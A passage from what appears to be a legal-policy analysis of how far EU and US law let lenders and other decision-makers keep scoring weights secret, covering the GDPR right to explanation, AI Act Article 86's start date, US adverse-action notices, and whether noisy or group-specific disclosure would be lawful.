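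The company must also explain why it reported a good rating to CK when the refusal was based on a poor one. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Review by a regulator or court comes close to Cofone and Strandburg's remedy, because an independent body sees everything and decides what the applicant should learn.

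The ruling leaves decision-makers considerable freedom over detail. A bank can choose whether to give weights, ranges or examples, as long as people can understand what it did with their data. However, Cofone and Strandburg cite research finding that companies' AI disclosures under the GDPR are often vague, incomplete or of no practical use.

But for a linear score, even a few examples can reveal the exact weights. Take an applicant with 0.5 on both features, whose score is 0.75. The cut-off is 1, so she is 0.25 short. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with 0.25 more on repayment or 0.5 more on unused credit. Each change is worth exactly the points she lacked, so the weights are

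0.25/0.25 = 1 for repayment and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for unused credit.

Even if the bank didn't tell her how far short she was, she could work out that repayment counts twice as much. A bank that published a noisy description of its weights would therefore reveal the exact ones once it explained its refusals this way. Refused applicants could pass the weights on, and applicants with the best-connected friends would probably hear first.

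Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR also require companies to provide the same kind of information when they collect someone's data, whether or not they later refuse that person. Most of the models in earlier sections concern what people know before they apply, so this duty is more relevant to gaming than disclosure after a refusal.

Public bodies that look for fraud can keep more secret. The GDPR lets governments pass laws that restrict these rights to prevent crime or protect tax revenue, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The SyRI judgment shows that courts can still find the resulting secrecy excessive.

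### The AI Act and its uncertain start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring and recruitment, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary.

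Unlike the GDPR's right, the AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It also lets a decision-maker give less detail, since the "main elements" of a refusal could be a few factors without weights. The Act covers only AI systems, so a points table that officials drew up by hand may fall outside it.

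It isn't clear whether people can use the Article 86 right yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as credit scoring, and explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act.

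Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not appear to cover it, and people have arguably had the right it grants since August 2026. However, the delay does cover the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. One could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027, because no system is formally high-risk before then. Until that date, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

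### What American lenders must reveal

United States law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. Its strongest disclosure duties concern credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

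The federal rules also require the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

Lenders have some choice over which reasons for denying credit come first. Under the official commentary on the rules, they can, for example, compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

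| Compared with | Average points for repayment | Average points for unused credit | Her largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 0.85 | 0.2 | Repayment, by 0.35 |
| All applicants | 0.6 | 0.4 | Unused credit, by 0.3 |

If the lender listed only one reason, it could name either the factor that would encourage her to pay her bills on time or the one that would encourage her to open cards she doesn't need.

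A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender refuses an applicant based on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must tell the applicant her score, the range of possible scores and usually up to four factors that lowered her score the most. These notices arrive after the decision, and neither law requires a lender to publish its weights beforehand.

Job applicants are entitled to less information. Cofone and Strandburg point out that US employment and housing law bans the use of characteristics such as race and sex but does not require employers or landlords to disclose their criteria. However, an employer that rejects someone because of a credit or background report must give them a copy of the report.

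### Would deliberately noisy disclosure be lawful?

Neither the Dun & Bradstreet ruling nor the American notice rules deal with deliberate noise, so the answers here are inferences from what they require.

| Disclosure | EU, under the GDPR | US credit law |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the factors only | Probably too little for someone who asks about a decision | Enough for a refusal notice, if they are the main reasons |
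| A true range for each weight | Possibly enough, if people can understand its effect | Allowed, but not required |
| A set of possible rules, including decoys | Probably too little once someone asks which rule applied | Reasons must come from the real rule |
| Weights with random error | Probably unlawful as an explanation | Not allowed in the reasons, and risky elsewhere |
| Different precision by race or sex | Almost certainly unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful |

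Adding noise to a statement about the scoring rule usually makes it false, while a vague statement can still be true. With enough noise to close the utility gap for naive people, the bank would tell many applicants that unused credit lowers the score, which isn't how it actually scored them. In the United States, a bank doesn't have to publish any weights, but federal law forbids deceiving consumers about financial products, and a false figure could mislead people into spending money.

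The bank could label its figures as containing random errors. That would make the statement honest, but it still wouldn't give applicants a clear account of how the bank scored them. The label would also make the noise less useful for closing the gap, because the noise works best on people who take the figures at face value.

Hikri and Rosenfeld's decoys face a similar problem. When someone asks about an automated decision, the GDPR requires the explanation to concern the rule that the decision-maker applied, so in effect only that rule can be announced to them. The decision-maker could still use decoys before people apply, but its duty to inform people when it collects their data makes this doubtful too.

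### Would disclosure that differs by group be lawful?

In the model, giving the two groups different information works much better than giving everyone the same noise. If the bank tells the higher-cost group the exact weights and gives the lower-cost group a noisy description with σ ≈ 0.53, both groups have a net gain of 0.167 when people are naive, compared with 0.034 under the same noise for everyone. This is still levelling down. Compared with telling everyone the exact weights, the lower-cost group loses more than half of its gain and the higher-cost group is no better off.

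This design is also the hardest to defend in law. EU law forbids treating people less favourably because of their race or sex when they seek goods and services such as loans, and the GDPR gives the right to an explanation to individuals, not groups. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on grounds including race, sex and age in any aspect of a credit transaction. Misinforming one racial group would be discrimination even if the aim was to help another. The policy would also be hard to sustain, because applicants who can raise their scores more easily could ask those who find it harder for the exact weights.

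The model defines groups by how hard it is for people to change their features, and the law doesn't generally protect people for having few savings. So a bank could in principle give less precise information to customers with large balances. But wealth is often correlated with race, age or sex, and European law also restricts neutral policies that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason.

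The same restriction could apply to a vague description that everyone receives. If members of one ethnic group mostly learn the real weights from friends while another group relies on the official description, the vagueness harms the second group more. The bank would have to show that it had a legitimate aim and could not achieve it in a less harmful way. That would be difficult if the bank could make the score harder to fake or explain it better.

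Giving one group extra help is easier to justify than giving another group worse information. EU law lets countries allow measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to race or sex. Help offered to only one race would be legally risky in the United States, but a bank can offer worked examples, translations and free advice to everyone who finds the rule hard to understand.
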